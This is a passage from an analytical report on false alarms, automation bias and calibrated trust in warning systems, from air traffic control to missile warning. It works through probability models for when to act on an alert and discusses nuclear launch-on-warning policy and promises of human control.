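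A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), gives slightly different totals (497 alerts from five facilities, 47 per cent of them false). It also reports that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) had similar results but drew a more worried conclusion. They examined 607 conflict alerts along with voice recordings. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the alerts at centres handling cruising aircraft, or to 44 per cent of those nearer airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. In 67 per cent of the conflicts they did respond to, controllers had acted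 before the alert. The researchers estimate that 81–87 per cent of conflict alerts were unnecessary because they gave controllers no useful information. They warn that so many unnecessary alerts can desensitize controllers to genuine ones.

These studies are reassuring about ordinary traffic, but less so about a rare emergency. At least 267 of the 607 alerts went unanswered without an error. Even if those 267 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with an error rate as high as one in 90 unanswered alerts. The two studies also may not be independent, since Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis and both used data from five en-route facilities.

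Several differences could explain why the controllers and the students responded differently. Probably the most important is that controllers had the aircraft on their screens, so they could check an alert against what they were already watching and dismiss it for a reason. Bliss's students could judge an alarm only by its past record. According to Wickens and colleagues, when a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied less when it gave an alert. Missile-warning officers cannot see a missile from their desks, so their position may be closer to that of controllers facing a conflict that is hard to picture.

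A controller who ignores a true alert may also cause hundreds of deaths, while a student loses two points. An alert that is true 55 per cent of the time is also quite a good one. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier work by Getty and others in which people responded promptly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, and clearly slowed down only at 25 per cent. Controllers elsewhere work with far worse alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes an extreme case in West Africa, where its 2024 review of a control system classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over eleven months as false, leaving 0.6 per cent true.

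The remaining experiments by Manzey and colleagues support the explanation based on raw data. The students did the same job, but could now open a picture of the container that always showed the right answer.

| What the students could do | How many ignored nearly all alarms |
|---|---|
| No check possible | 16 of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less |
| Check in about 8 seconds | None of the 32 whose alarms were true 10 or 30 per cent of the time |
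| Check in about 14 seconds | 3 of all 60 ignored more than 80 per cent |
| Check available, plus a third task | 3 of the 12 whose alarms were true 10 per cent of the time |

Once students could check the alarms, they investigated most of them, even when nine in ten were false. Making the check nearly twice as long changed little, but giving the students more to do brought back some of the cry-wolf effect. A busy crew may therefore start to ignore alerts it would have checked on a quiet day.

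### Automation bias

Operators can also rely too much on automation. They may act on a false alert without checking it enough, or miss an event because the machine did not report it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed the second error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students watched instruments in a simulated flight. When a usually reliable aid failed to report certain events, the students using it caught about 59 per cent of them. Students with the same instruments but no aid caught about 97 per cent of those events.

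In *Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave 25 airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. Pilots shut down the engine even though its other instruments looked normal. About two-thirds later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, much as some of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that never happened.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A related problem, complacency about monitoring an automated system, appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and practice alone does not remove it.

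An operator can distrust a system and still accept its mistakes. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the students whose aid gave false alarms knew that it did, and they took four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid, but they still agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms. The students with the miss-prone aid agreed with it in only 5 per cent of the cases where it missed a failure. Slower responses are therefore weak evidence that an operator is checking well, especially when the raw data are hard to read.

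A more reliable alarm can lead to more wrong decisions. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could check each alarm in eight seconds. Those whose alarms were true 10 per cent of the time responded correctly to about 98 per cent of them. Those whose alarms were true 90 per cent of the time responded correctly to 87 per cent, because they often acted without checking. Acting on an unchecked alarm in this group had the same 10 per cent chance of being wrong as ignoring one in the other group, and either mistake lost two points. The students seem to have minded a miss more than a false alarm, or found it easier to err by doing what the machine suggested. In a weapons system, following the machine's suggestion without checking could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

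Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Participants gave a first answer, received advice described as coming from an AI or from a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

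This does not show that a short course on AI is worse than none, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and probably also in education and much else. Finding out how a course affects crews would require giving it to some crews and not others.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write of "apparent over-reliance" and argue that the label can hide several different causes. An operator who fails to react to a threat when no alarm sounds may be lazy or overloaded, or may have reasonably taken the silence as a sign of safety because the system is nearly always right. Telling operators to be more careful might help the lazy one, but it would do little for the overloaded one, who needs fewer tasks.

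### Graded alerts, raw data and judging first

A graded alert shows how likely it is to be true, for example by marking some alerts "probable" and others "possible". Suppose that 30 of 100 alerts are true and the operator cannot check them. Ignoring them all gives 70 right decisions. If the system marks 25 as probable, and 20 of those are true, responding only to the probable alerts gives 85 right decisions. But ten real attacks remain among the 75 alerts marked "possible", of which only 13 per cent are true. Grading therefore reduces the cry-wolf problem for probable alerts but worsens it for possible ones.

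Results for likelihood alarms are mixed. Manzey and colleagues report that they improved decisions significantly in an experiment where people had no other information. Colcombe's dissertation, which tested pilots' traffic alerts with two and three levels, found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the harm that a lower threshold did to other tasks. This may be because a "possible" alert still interrupts, however modest its wording. Allendoerfer and colleagues also recommended graded alerts for controllers, but theirs became more prominent as a situation grew more urgent. Urgency is separate from likelihood, since a red light for a missile ten minutes away does not show whether the missile exists. A display that uses one colour scale for both will confuse people.

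Access to raw data is the best-supported remedy, at least for the cry-wolf effect, but checking takes time. In Manzey and colleagues' groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check them completed 19 per cent fewer orders in their other task than students who couldn't. A more important limitation is that the picture they opened was always correct and easy to interpret. Dixon's students could also see the raw data, but the gauge was hard to read, and they still accepted a third of the false alarms. A link to a blurred frame or a page of network logs may therefore let people appear to check an alert without much of the benefit of checking.

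The third remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance and sometimes improved the joint results of person and machine. Answering first doesn't remove the bias entirely, since Horowitz and Kahn's participants also did so and some still changed their answers to match the advice.

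An independent human judgement is harder to arrange for alerts than for ordinary advice, because the alert itself reveals the machine's conclusion. A gun-detection reviewer who sees only flagged frames knows that the software has detected a gun in each one. The system could mix in unflagged frames and have the reviewer say what the person is holding, without mentioning a gun. But if half the frames were unflagged, the reviewer would have twice as many to examine. Where seconds matter, a second person who hasn't been told what the software detected is probably a better choice.

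In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. So an AI-written explanation of why an alert is serious may make a false alert more convincing, while a link to the underlying record gives the checker some chance of finding the error.

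Ventura and colleagues tried warning people about a system's weaknesses in advance. In October 2025 they asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the result. Five groups received different introductions. One showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer. Only that introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance, and only in their ratings of individual cases. People did not become steadily better calibrated over the 15 cases, and the set of cases they saw mattered much more than the introduction. Since everyone saw the same kind of map, the study can't show whether the map itself helped. It does suggest that a handful of examples during training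 won't teach a crew when to doubt a system.

### From students to trained crews

Most of these experiments used students, who made many decisions in a short time. In Manzey and colleagues' least reliable condition, a student met about 38 false alarms in a 13-minute block. In the missile-warning example, the same number would take about 38 years. An officer on a three-year posting would see about three serious false alarms and would learn the system's reputation mainly from colleagues, so the laboratory response rates are not a reliable guide to how that officer would respond. Security analysts, who may see hundreds of alerts a day, are much closer to the students in how often they face alerts.

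Before the experiment began, the students also learned how reliable their alarm was. During practice, a buzzer sounded when they made a mistake, and the researchers then gave them the true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. Missile-warning crews have no attacks from which to learn a hit rate. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that studies of trust calibration generally assume a known right answer and a fixed question. Those assumptions fit the identification of one aircraft fairly well but fit a political crisis badly, because the officers may not know what kind of attack to expect or whether their sensors could detect it.

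Some findings still seem likely to apply to real threat alerts. Pilots and other experts make automation errors, as students do, so professional training doesn't reliably prevent them. Workload changes the behaviour of both experts and students, and a crew would probably be busier during a real attack than at any other time in its career. Working in a team may help if its members examine different evidence, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives no reason to think that adding people is enough.

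Orders can also make crews act on an alert even if they doubt it. On 6 June 1980, three days after a false alarm, SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again because their instructions required it whether or not they trusted the display. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding rules of this kind where a missed threat would do great harm and nobody can check an alarm, and point out that airline pilots already have to obey their collision-avoidance system. The rule suits a collision warning because a needless climb or descent does little harm. For a missile alert, it suits only steps that are as easy to undo, such as starting an engine or calling the sensor site.

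## How far to trust a system that has given false alarms

A standing order can make a crew start its engines even if the crew doubts the display. The officer who assesses the alert has more freedom and must decide how much less to trust a system that has been wrong before. After the simulated raid of November 1979, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence". Wright also quotes his complaint that people had become complacent about them. The opposite mistake is to ignore a system that would still detect a real attack.

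### What false alarms leave unknown

Operators estimate the false-alarm rate by counting false alarms. They can learn very little about the hit rate from the same count, because during each false alarm there was no attack for the system to detect or miss. A system that has given ten false alarms might detect 99 per cent of attacks, or half of them.

A rise in false alarms doesn't show whether a system has become more or less likely to detect a real threat. Suppose false alarms rise from 1 to 2.5 a year. If engineers have lowered the alert threshold, the hit rate has also risen, from 95 to about 97 per cent on the bell-curve model, but if a sensor is wearing out, the hit rate has probably fallen.

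Where no attack has occurred, operators have to estimate the hit rate from tests and from harmless events that resemble an attack. Foreign test launches are probably the best of these. Suppose satellites could have seen 60 test launches and detected 57, and radar tracks or public announcements revealed the other three. The estimated hit rate is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 86 to 99 per cent.

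A test launch only partly resembles an attack. According to the National Security Archive, the US warning satellites could help distinguish the two by the number of launches and their trajectories. A single test therefore shows whether the sensor works, but not whether the system can cope with hundreds of missiles at once. Also, nobody jams the radars or cuts the communications lines during a test. A 1982 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reports that congressional investigators thought NORAD's obsolete computers could break down and leave the United States without warning of a real attack. Counting detected test launches would not show how often that might happen in a war.

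Uncertainty about the hit rate matters more when the system gives no alert than when it gives one. If the hit rate in a real attack were 50 per cent instead of 95, an alert would be about half as likely to be true, and the officer would still have to check it. But half of all attacks would come without an alert, instead of one in 20.

### Four more false alarms in a year

The missile-warning example assumed one false alarm a year. Suppose we give that assumption about the same weight as one year of observation with one false alarm, and the system then gives four false alarms the next year. The gamma-Poisson update combines the assumption with the new count.

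The Poisson part assumes that false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate. The gamma distribution describes what the operators believe about that rate, and it behaves like a record of r alarms in t years. After k more alarms in s years, the operators simply add the two records together. The mean of the new distribution, as lecture notes from Clark University derive it, is

estimated rate = (r + k) / (t + s) = (1 + 4) / (1 + 1) = 2.5 a year

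The result lies between the one alarm a year that the operators expected and the four they got. It is still very uncertain. On this model there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between about 1 and 4.6 a year.

If an attack is expected once in 1,000 years and the system detects 95 per cent of attacks, the probability that an alert is true falls from 0.095 to 0.038 per cent after the bad year. In the severe crisis, it falls from 8.7 to 3.7 per cent. But the chance of an attack in an ordinary ten-minute window is 1 in 53 million, so even after the bad year, an attack is about 20,000 times more likely than usual when there is an alert.

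The alert therefore still deserves checking, since the effort of calling the sensor site is tiny compared with the harm an unnoticed attack could do. By itself, the alert justifies less action than it did a year earlier, and it needs more support. Confirmation by the independent sensor in the earlier example would have raised the probability to 47 per cent before the four false alarms, but raises it to only 27 per cent after them. Time quotes a 1980 memorandum in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, took a similar view. He told President Carter to expect misleading indications "from time to time", and said there was no chance that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

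### Why one trust score is too coarse

NORAD had a similar year, with four false warnings of a large attack between November 1979 and June 1980. Test software caused the first, and one faulty circuit caused the other three. The Poisson model assumes that alarms are independent, but three alarms from the same circuit are closer to a single repeated failure. Counting the two faults instead of the four alarms gives an estimated rate of (1 + 2) / (1 + 1), or 1.5 new faults a year.

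Sorting the record by cause also shows which part of the system to distrust.

| False alarm | Where the error arose | What deserved less trust afterwards | What deserved as much as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | The Mount Hebo radar took a falling rocket body for a missile | That radar's reports of single, low objects | The satellites and other radars |
| November 1979 | Test data entered NORAD's live computer system | Every display fed by that system | Data sent directly from the sensors |
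| May and June 1980 | A circuit corrupted NORAD's outgoing messages | The displays that received those messages | The sensors and NORAD's own display |

A single score for the whole warning system would have fallen after each false alarm, lowering trust in the satellites too. Yet in November and June, officers recognized the alarms as false partly because the satellites had raised no alert.

Conditions matter as much as causes. Suppose a radar gives five false alarms in a year, four of them during 30 days of naval exercises and one in the other 335 days. The average is five a year, but the rate is equivalent to about 49 a year during exercises and 1.1 a year outside them. An alert on a quiet day is therefore roughly 45 times more likely to be true than one during an exercise, if attacks are equally likely on both. (An enemy who knows this may prefer to attack during an exercise.)

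A good record in quiet times can also hide a tendency to fail under pressure. In *U.S. early warning system ‘a $15 billion bungle’*, a 1981 article in Papers Past, officials say that Wimmex, the US military's worldwide command computer network, had failed during every military crisis of the previous decade. The officials were unnamed and were describing a draft audit, so the claim may be exaggerated. If it was even half true, the network's average performance over all days would have greatly overstated its reliability in a crisis.

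Separate records each contain very few alarms. The gamma-Poisson update can compensate by using the whole network's record as the starting point for each sensor. Training slides from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, apply this method to power cuts at nuclear plants. Industry-wide data supply a starting record equivalent to 1.58 events in 43.96 years, or 0.036 a year. One event in 9.2 years of new data would alone suggest 0.109 a year. Combining the two gives 2.58 events in 53.16 years, or 0.049 a year. Likewise, one bad year at one radar should raise the estimate for that radar without overwhelming what is known about similar ones.

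### After a repair, an unexplained alarm or an update

If engineers were certain that they had removed the faulty circuit, they could exclude its three alarms. That would leave two alarms in two years, and the estimate would return to one a year. But NORAD's first fix, the software it installed after 3 June 1980, failed three days later. If operators give a new repair an 80 per cent chance of having worked, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the circuit will keep producing false alarms. It accounts for 1.5 of the estimated 2.5 alarms a year, so the new estimate is 1 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 1.3 a year, and the probability that an alert is true is 0.073 per cent.

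The rarer a fault is, the longer it takes for an absence of false alarms to confirm a repair. The circuit produced three false warnings in ten days, so a month without one, with the same equipment running, would have been strong evidence that the repair had worked. If a fault appears about once a year, even a failed repair would leave a 37 per cent chance of no false alarms in the next year and a 5 per cent chance of none in three years. For rare faults, engineers need to reproduce the failure on purpose and show that the repair stops it.

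Fixing one cause of false alarms leaves the others in place. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, expected the new message formats and error checks to prevent alerts like those of June 1980, but concluded that the computer system as a whole fell short of what missile warning required. A repair can also make a system miss real threats, for example if a new error check rejects a real warning that was slightly damaged in transmission. After a repair, engineers therefore also have to repeat the detection tests.

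An alarm that nobody can explain should stay in the record under "cause unknown". The alarm of November 1979 partly belongs there, because NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Deleting such an alarm as a glitch makes the estimated false alarm rate too low and means nobody looks for the cause.

In computer networks, an unexplained alert may be real. Suppose a security team closes 100 alerts in a week as false, ten of them without finding a cause, and two of those ten were real intrusions. The team's count of false alarms is off by only two, but two intruders are inside the network. An analyst who finds no cause should record the alert as "nothing found" rather than "explained and harmless".

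After a software or model update, the old record only partly applies to the system. Operators can allow for this by giving the record less weight. If they scale the five false alarms in two years down to a fifth, they have one alarm in 0.4 years, and the estimate is still 2.5 a year, but new evidence now changes it more. A year without a false alarm lowers it to 1 / 1.4, or 0.7 a year, whereas with the full record it would fall only to 5 / 3, or 1.7.

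How much weight to give a system's past record after an update is a judgement that depends on what changed. A new colour scheme on a display hardly affects the record's relevance, but a retrained classifier might need to be judged almost afresh, since retraining can change its errors anywhere, including on cases that the old version handled well. Fewer alarms don't necessarily mean a better system, because raising the alarm threshold also reduces them. Before an update goes live, engineers should therefore run recordings of past launches and past false alarms through both versions and compare correct detections as well as errors.

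### Lee and See's calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, is the standard account of how much an operator ought to trust a machine. It also draws on research into trust between people. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the machine. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to use it, or distrust it but have no alternative.

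Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Their advice to designers is to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust". They add three further properties:

- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer who feels much the same about a detector with one false alarm a year and one with 50 has poor resolution.
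- Functional specificity means attaching trust to particular parts. An officer who doubted the satellites because of the circuit of June 1980 would have lacked it.
- Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as capability changes, for instance when the weather worsens or a repair succeeds.

People can manage some of this unaided. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Trust also followed failures with a delay. In its simplest form, the model is

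dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is the present level of trust, T* is the level that the system's current performance would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant. After a time τ, trust has moved 63 per cent of the way. A time-series model of this general kind accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance.

Those operators saw the automation at work continually. Missile-warning officers see too few false alarms to calibrate their trust by experience, so they have to rely on a written record. Hearsay is a poor substitute because it can mislead. Lee and See describe a study in which a rumour that the alarms were more accurate than they were counteracted the cry-wolf effect.

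Several of their other findings suggest that feelings can be a poor guide to how far to trust a system. A system's worst behaviour affects trust disproportionately, and a poor start lowers trust long after the system has improved. Small unpredictable faults can reduce trust more than large constant ones, which is partly sensible because an operator can correct for a constant error but not for an erratic one.

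An operator whose trust in a system matches its reliability still has to decide what to do about an alert. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60 to 90 per cent. A missile alert that is true 0.1 per cent of the time falls far below that range but is worth checking.

### Whether to measure trust or reliance

Researchers disagree about what to measure to tell whether people use a system well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on advice appropriately. A person may give high ratings to a system that agrees with them when both are wrong. An older result in Lee and See's review supports this argument. In one condition, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while those who scored low detected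 18.7 per cent.

There are three rival ways to measure reliance. The first, which Raees and Papangelis call traditional, is to count how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). In the "appropriateness" view, researchers also record what each person thought before seeing the advice. In the "dominance" view, they assess whether the machine's influence made the final decision better or worse.

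An invented example shows what the first judgement adds. An analyst assesses 40 test cases before and after seeing a detector's label, which is right in 30 of them. In 10 of those 30, the analyst is wrong at first and corrects the answer in 8, so the relative AI reliance is 80 per cent. In the 10 cases that the detector gets wrong, the analyst is right at first in 6 but keeps the answer in only 3, so the relative self-reliance is 50 per cent. If the analyst changes no other answers, accuracy rises from 65 to 78 per cent. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the analyst gives up half of the correct judgements that the detector contradicts.

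Measuring how far to trust such a system requires cases with known answers and a judgement made before the alert. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices and seven only simulated the AI, so the exact percentages will not carry over to trained crews.

Questionnaires remain popular because they are cheap and can be given before anyone has used the system. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, used samples of 711 and 227 people to work out how to interpret one such scale. They treat both complete trust and strong distrust as warning signs, which is better than treating the highest score as the best. But their respondents had only watched short videos about facial recognition, and the researchers chose the desirable range on conceptual grounds. Nobody can tell whether moderate trust in the technology is too low or too high without measuring how well it works.

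Benk and Sokol object to both sides. They treat relying on a machine as one of several strategies for handling uncertainty, alongside following rules, taking small steps and waiting. They also reject the idea that decision theory can supply a standard for judging reliance. But a duty officer's choice is fairly narrow, usually whether to check, report or recommend something reversible. For such choices, reliance in tests is the more useful measure, provided that evaluators judge each response by the likelihood of a threat and the possible consequences at the time. If they scored by outcome alone, they would count an officer who checked a false alert as having "over-relied" on it. Trust ratings can also help to explain why a crew checked too little.

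### Software that estimates trust during use

Some researchers want the machine to monitor the operator's trust and respond to it. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a model to data from 51 people supervising an autonomous system. The model switches between equations so that good and bad performance can affect trust unequally, and it updates only when the system and the supervisor communicate. They suggest it could track trust with few questionnaires.

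Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust (H) and the system's trustworthiness (M). If H − M exceeds a threshold, the software treats the user as over-trusting and displays a warning. In 144 recorded steps over 15 sessions, on hiring, financial and legal tasks, it reacted to changes as intended but departed from its design in three ways. It started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, it did not react differently when more was at stake despite its allowance for risk, and it responded to over-trust by giving explanations. In the six cases they observed, a very small number, it was always correcting the answer that narrowed the gap.

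The number M also doesn't show how much of the evidence is undecided, which matters for alarms. It equals the share of evidence in the system's favour plus half of the undecided share. A system with 65 per cent of the evidence for it and 35 per cent against scores 0.65, and so does a system with 30 per cent for it and 70 per cent undecided. The evidence on a missile-warning system's hit rate is much more like the second case. Ding and colleagues conclude that the comparison should use the evidence rather than the two numbers.

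The estimate of the user's trust is doubtful for a different reason. About 85 per cent of it depends on whether the user accepts or rejects the chatbot's output, so a bomber crew that started its engines because standing orders required it would appear very trusting, even if it doubted the alert.

### Deliberate false alarms

The calculation so far covers only accidental false alarms. An adversary can also trigger false alarms to exhaust responders or convince them that alerts mean nothing.

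In 1973 Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and released them again. Israel strengthened its forces that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack came. When Egypt and Syria massed troops in the autumn, under cover of an Egyptian exercise, Israeli military intelligence considered war unlikely until shortly before the attack on 6 October. This was partly because of the earlier alarms and partly because Israeli analysts believed that Egypt would not fight without better aircraft and missiles.

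Something similar can happen to a single person. In September 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's network repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval. Uber reported that the contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Someone worn out from checking alerts is more likely to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real threat.

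Rammurthy, who heads the security company eScan, describes how an attacker could do this to a whole security team, with weeks of suspicious logins and file transfers that turn out to be nothing. His scenario is hypothetical and he sells security software, but the imbalance in effort is plausible. An attacker can generate a suspicious event in seconds, and an analyst may need ten minutes to dismiss it. At that rate, dismissing a hundred events would take nearly 17 hours. The detector can be working perfectly throughout, since the activity it reports does look like an attack.

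The gamma-Poisson update gives the wrong answer here because it uses past alarms to predict future ones. An adversary can start and stop causing false alarms at will, and may start because an attack is near. A burst of false alarms can then make the next alert more likely to be true.

Suppose a network detector normally gives two false alarms a day, and one alert in 1,000 is true. One day it gives ten, and the analysts find nothing behind any of them. At an average of two a day, chance would produce ten or more only about once in 60 years, so something has changed. If a new fault is producing ten false alarms a day, only about 0.02 per cent of alerts are now true. But suppose that one such burst in 21 is a deliberate campaign, and that one alert in 20 is real during a campaign because the attacker uses the noise as cover. The probability that the next alert is true is

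(20/21) × 0.0002 + (1/21) × 0.05 = 0.0026, or 0.26 per cent

This probability is 13 times the figure for a fault alone and more than twice the figure for an ordinary day. The inputs are invented, but the result depends mainly on the chance of a campaign. If that chance were one in 1,000 instead of one in 21, the probability would be 0.025 per cent, and the analysts would be right to suspect the equipment first.

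Alarms that someone caused on purpose therefore need their own record, separate from the detector's ordinary errors. The attacker may want analysts to suppress alerts that fit the pattern, so it is safer to group them by origin and have one analyst handle them together while the others continue their normal work. Rammurthy also recommends watching for unusual changes in the alerts and checking them against independent sources. A log kept on a separate machine could be one such source.

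## Acting before verification is complete and passing on the result

Officers may have to act before they know whether an alert is true, however much they trust the system. The right choice depends on the probability of an attack and on how much harm would come from acting on a false alert or failing to act on a true one. Once the checks are finished, everyone who heard about the alert has to hear the result. At a school in Maryland in 2025, reviewers rejected a gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later.

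### When acting beats waiting

Let p be the probability that there is an attack. F is the harm done by responding when there is none, and M is the harm that a response would prevent if there is one. Responding costs (1 − p)F on average and doing nothing costs pM. By the same reasoning as for discarding alerts, responding is better when

p > F / (F + M)

M is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that the response would prevent. A nuclear attack could kill millions of people, but starting a bomber's engines can save only the aircraft and its crew, so M is limited to what their survival is worth. Launching missiles in return mainly saves those missiles from being destroyed in their silos, and doesn't stop the ones already on their way.

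Often there is a third choice, which is to wait for one more check and respond only if it confirms the attack. Suppose the check confirms a share h₂ of real attacks and f₂ of false alarms, and the delay does extra harm D if the attack is real. The average cost of waiting is

p[(1 − h₂)M + h₂D] + (1 − p)f₂F

The first part covers real attacks, which the check misses or confirms late, and the second covers false alarms that it confirms. Waiting is worthwhile if the total is lower than both the cost of responding at once and the cost of doing nothing.

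The table shows two decisions from the missile-warning example. In the first, an officer has a single alert in ordinary times and could order bomber crews to start their engines. In the second, a president in a severe crisis has an alert that a second sensor has confirmed, and could launch missiles. About 1 per cent of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. In each case, the extra check is another sensor that shares no faults with the earlier ones. It confirms 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1 per cent of false alarms. The harm values are invented, and each column has its own scale.

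| | Start engines | Launch missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack | 0.095% | 89% |
| Harm of a false response (F) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harm that a response prevents (M) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Extra harm from delay (D) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Probability needed to respond | 0.01% | 91% |
| Average cost of responding now | 1.0 | 109 |
| Average cost of doing nothing | 9.5 | 89 |
| Average cost of waiting for the check | 1.4 | 47 |

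The officer should start the engines, although the alert is almost certainly false. The crews can shut them down if the next sensor shows nothing, so a mistake wastes only some fuel and sleep. If the check took a few seconds and the delay did no harm, waiting would be better, with a loss of about 0.5. This supports the Air Force's decision after June 1980 to have duty officers compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before readying the bombers.

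The president should wait, even though the attack is probably real. But if the two sensors shared no faults, the probability of an attack would be 99 per cent, and launching at once would have an average harm of only 11. The best choice depends on whether one false alarm in 100 has a common cause, and operators would need centuries of alarms to rule that out. The weights matter as much, because if a mistaken launch were 100 times as bad as losing the missiles, instead of ten times, the threshold for launching would rise to 99 per cent. Input errors of this size would hardly matter for the engines.

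Some steps are less reversible than they look. A dispatcher can recall a police car, but not after an officer has fired at someone.

An adversary may also mistake a precaution for preparation to attack. Suppose that a nuclear war would do 1,000,000 points of harm on the first column's scale, and that sending the bombers into the air would raise the chance of one by 1 in 100,000. That adds 10 points to the expected harm from a false response. The threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.11 per cent, and the alert no longer justifies the step. In November 1983, Soviet commanders readied some aircraft in East Germany and Poland in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians still dispute how frightened Moscow was.

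Officers can then mistake the adversary's reaction for confirmation of the original alert. If the adversary's forces would raise their readiness after seeing the bombers take off, whether or not they had planned an attack, that reaction is little evidence of one. Officers therefore need to know which of their own side's movements the adversary could have seen, and when.

### Launching missiles before impact

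An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Suppose the assessment of a satellite's report is ready by minute 5, and the order to fire back has to go out by minute 25 for the missiles to leave their silos in time. This leaves 20 minutes. Waiting for a radar near the attacker to confirm the report cuts that to 15, and waiting for one on home territory cuts it to five. Aides also have to find the president, explain the options and confirm the order. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

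If a submarine-launched missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, the same allowances leave the president two minutes to decide. In that case, a procedure meant to depend on the president's judgement is close to automatic.

The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose locations Russia and China know. Supporters of being able to launch them on warning argue that this deters an attacker who might otherwise hope to destroy most of them in a first strike, since the missiles may be gone before the attacker's warheads land. They add that having the option doesn't commit a president to using it, and that an order sent after the first explosions might not get through.

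The best reply is that American retaliation doesn't depend on the silos. The submarines at sea carry enough warheads to make a first strike suicidal, and an attacker would have to find all of them at once. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* kept the ability to launch under attack but stated that the United States did not rely on it for a credible response. Submarines may become easier to find, but governments would probably have years to adapt, far longer than a president has to decide whether to launch.

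The case for removing the option is based on the second column of the table. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, and a mistaken launch would very likely bring a real attack in return. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued for retiring the silo missiles altogether for this reason.

Defenders of the option can answer that officers caught every known false alarm before a launch. A stronger reply is that a country that had made its missiles slower to fire, for example by storing parts of them separately, could reverse the change in a crisis. Few precautions would alarm an adversary more, and each side might then race to get its missiles ready first.

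This is a good argument against taking missiles apart, but a weaker one against changing the plan. A president could keep the missiles ready to launch but decide never to launch them before a nuclear explosion had occurred. An adversary could not be sure the president would keep to this, so some deterrence would remain. That seems the better policy for the United States, which also has submarines. Russia would give up more because it depends more on land-based missiles. Congress, however, has repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of the silo missiles.

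### What promises of human control cover

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not legally binding and includes no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision, not the information behind it, so a president who ordered a launch because software had wrongly reported 200 missiles would still be complying with the statement.

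The American promise of 2022 went further than the text China accepted in Lima, because it also covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions. The Lima text does not cover the assessment of warnings. Britain and France made a promise similar to the American one in 2022. In February 2023 the US State Department included the same commitment in a proposed declaration on military AI, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out. A document from a conference in Seoul in September 2024 also included the commitment, but China did not endorse it.

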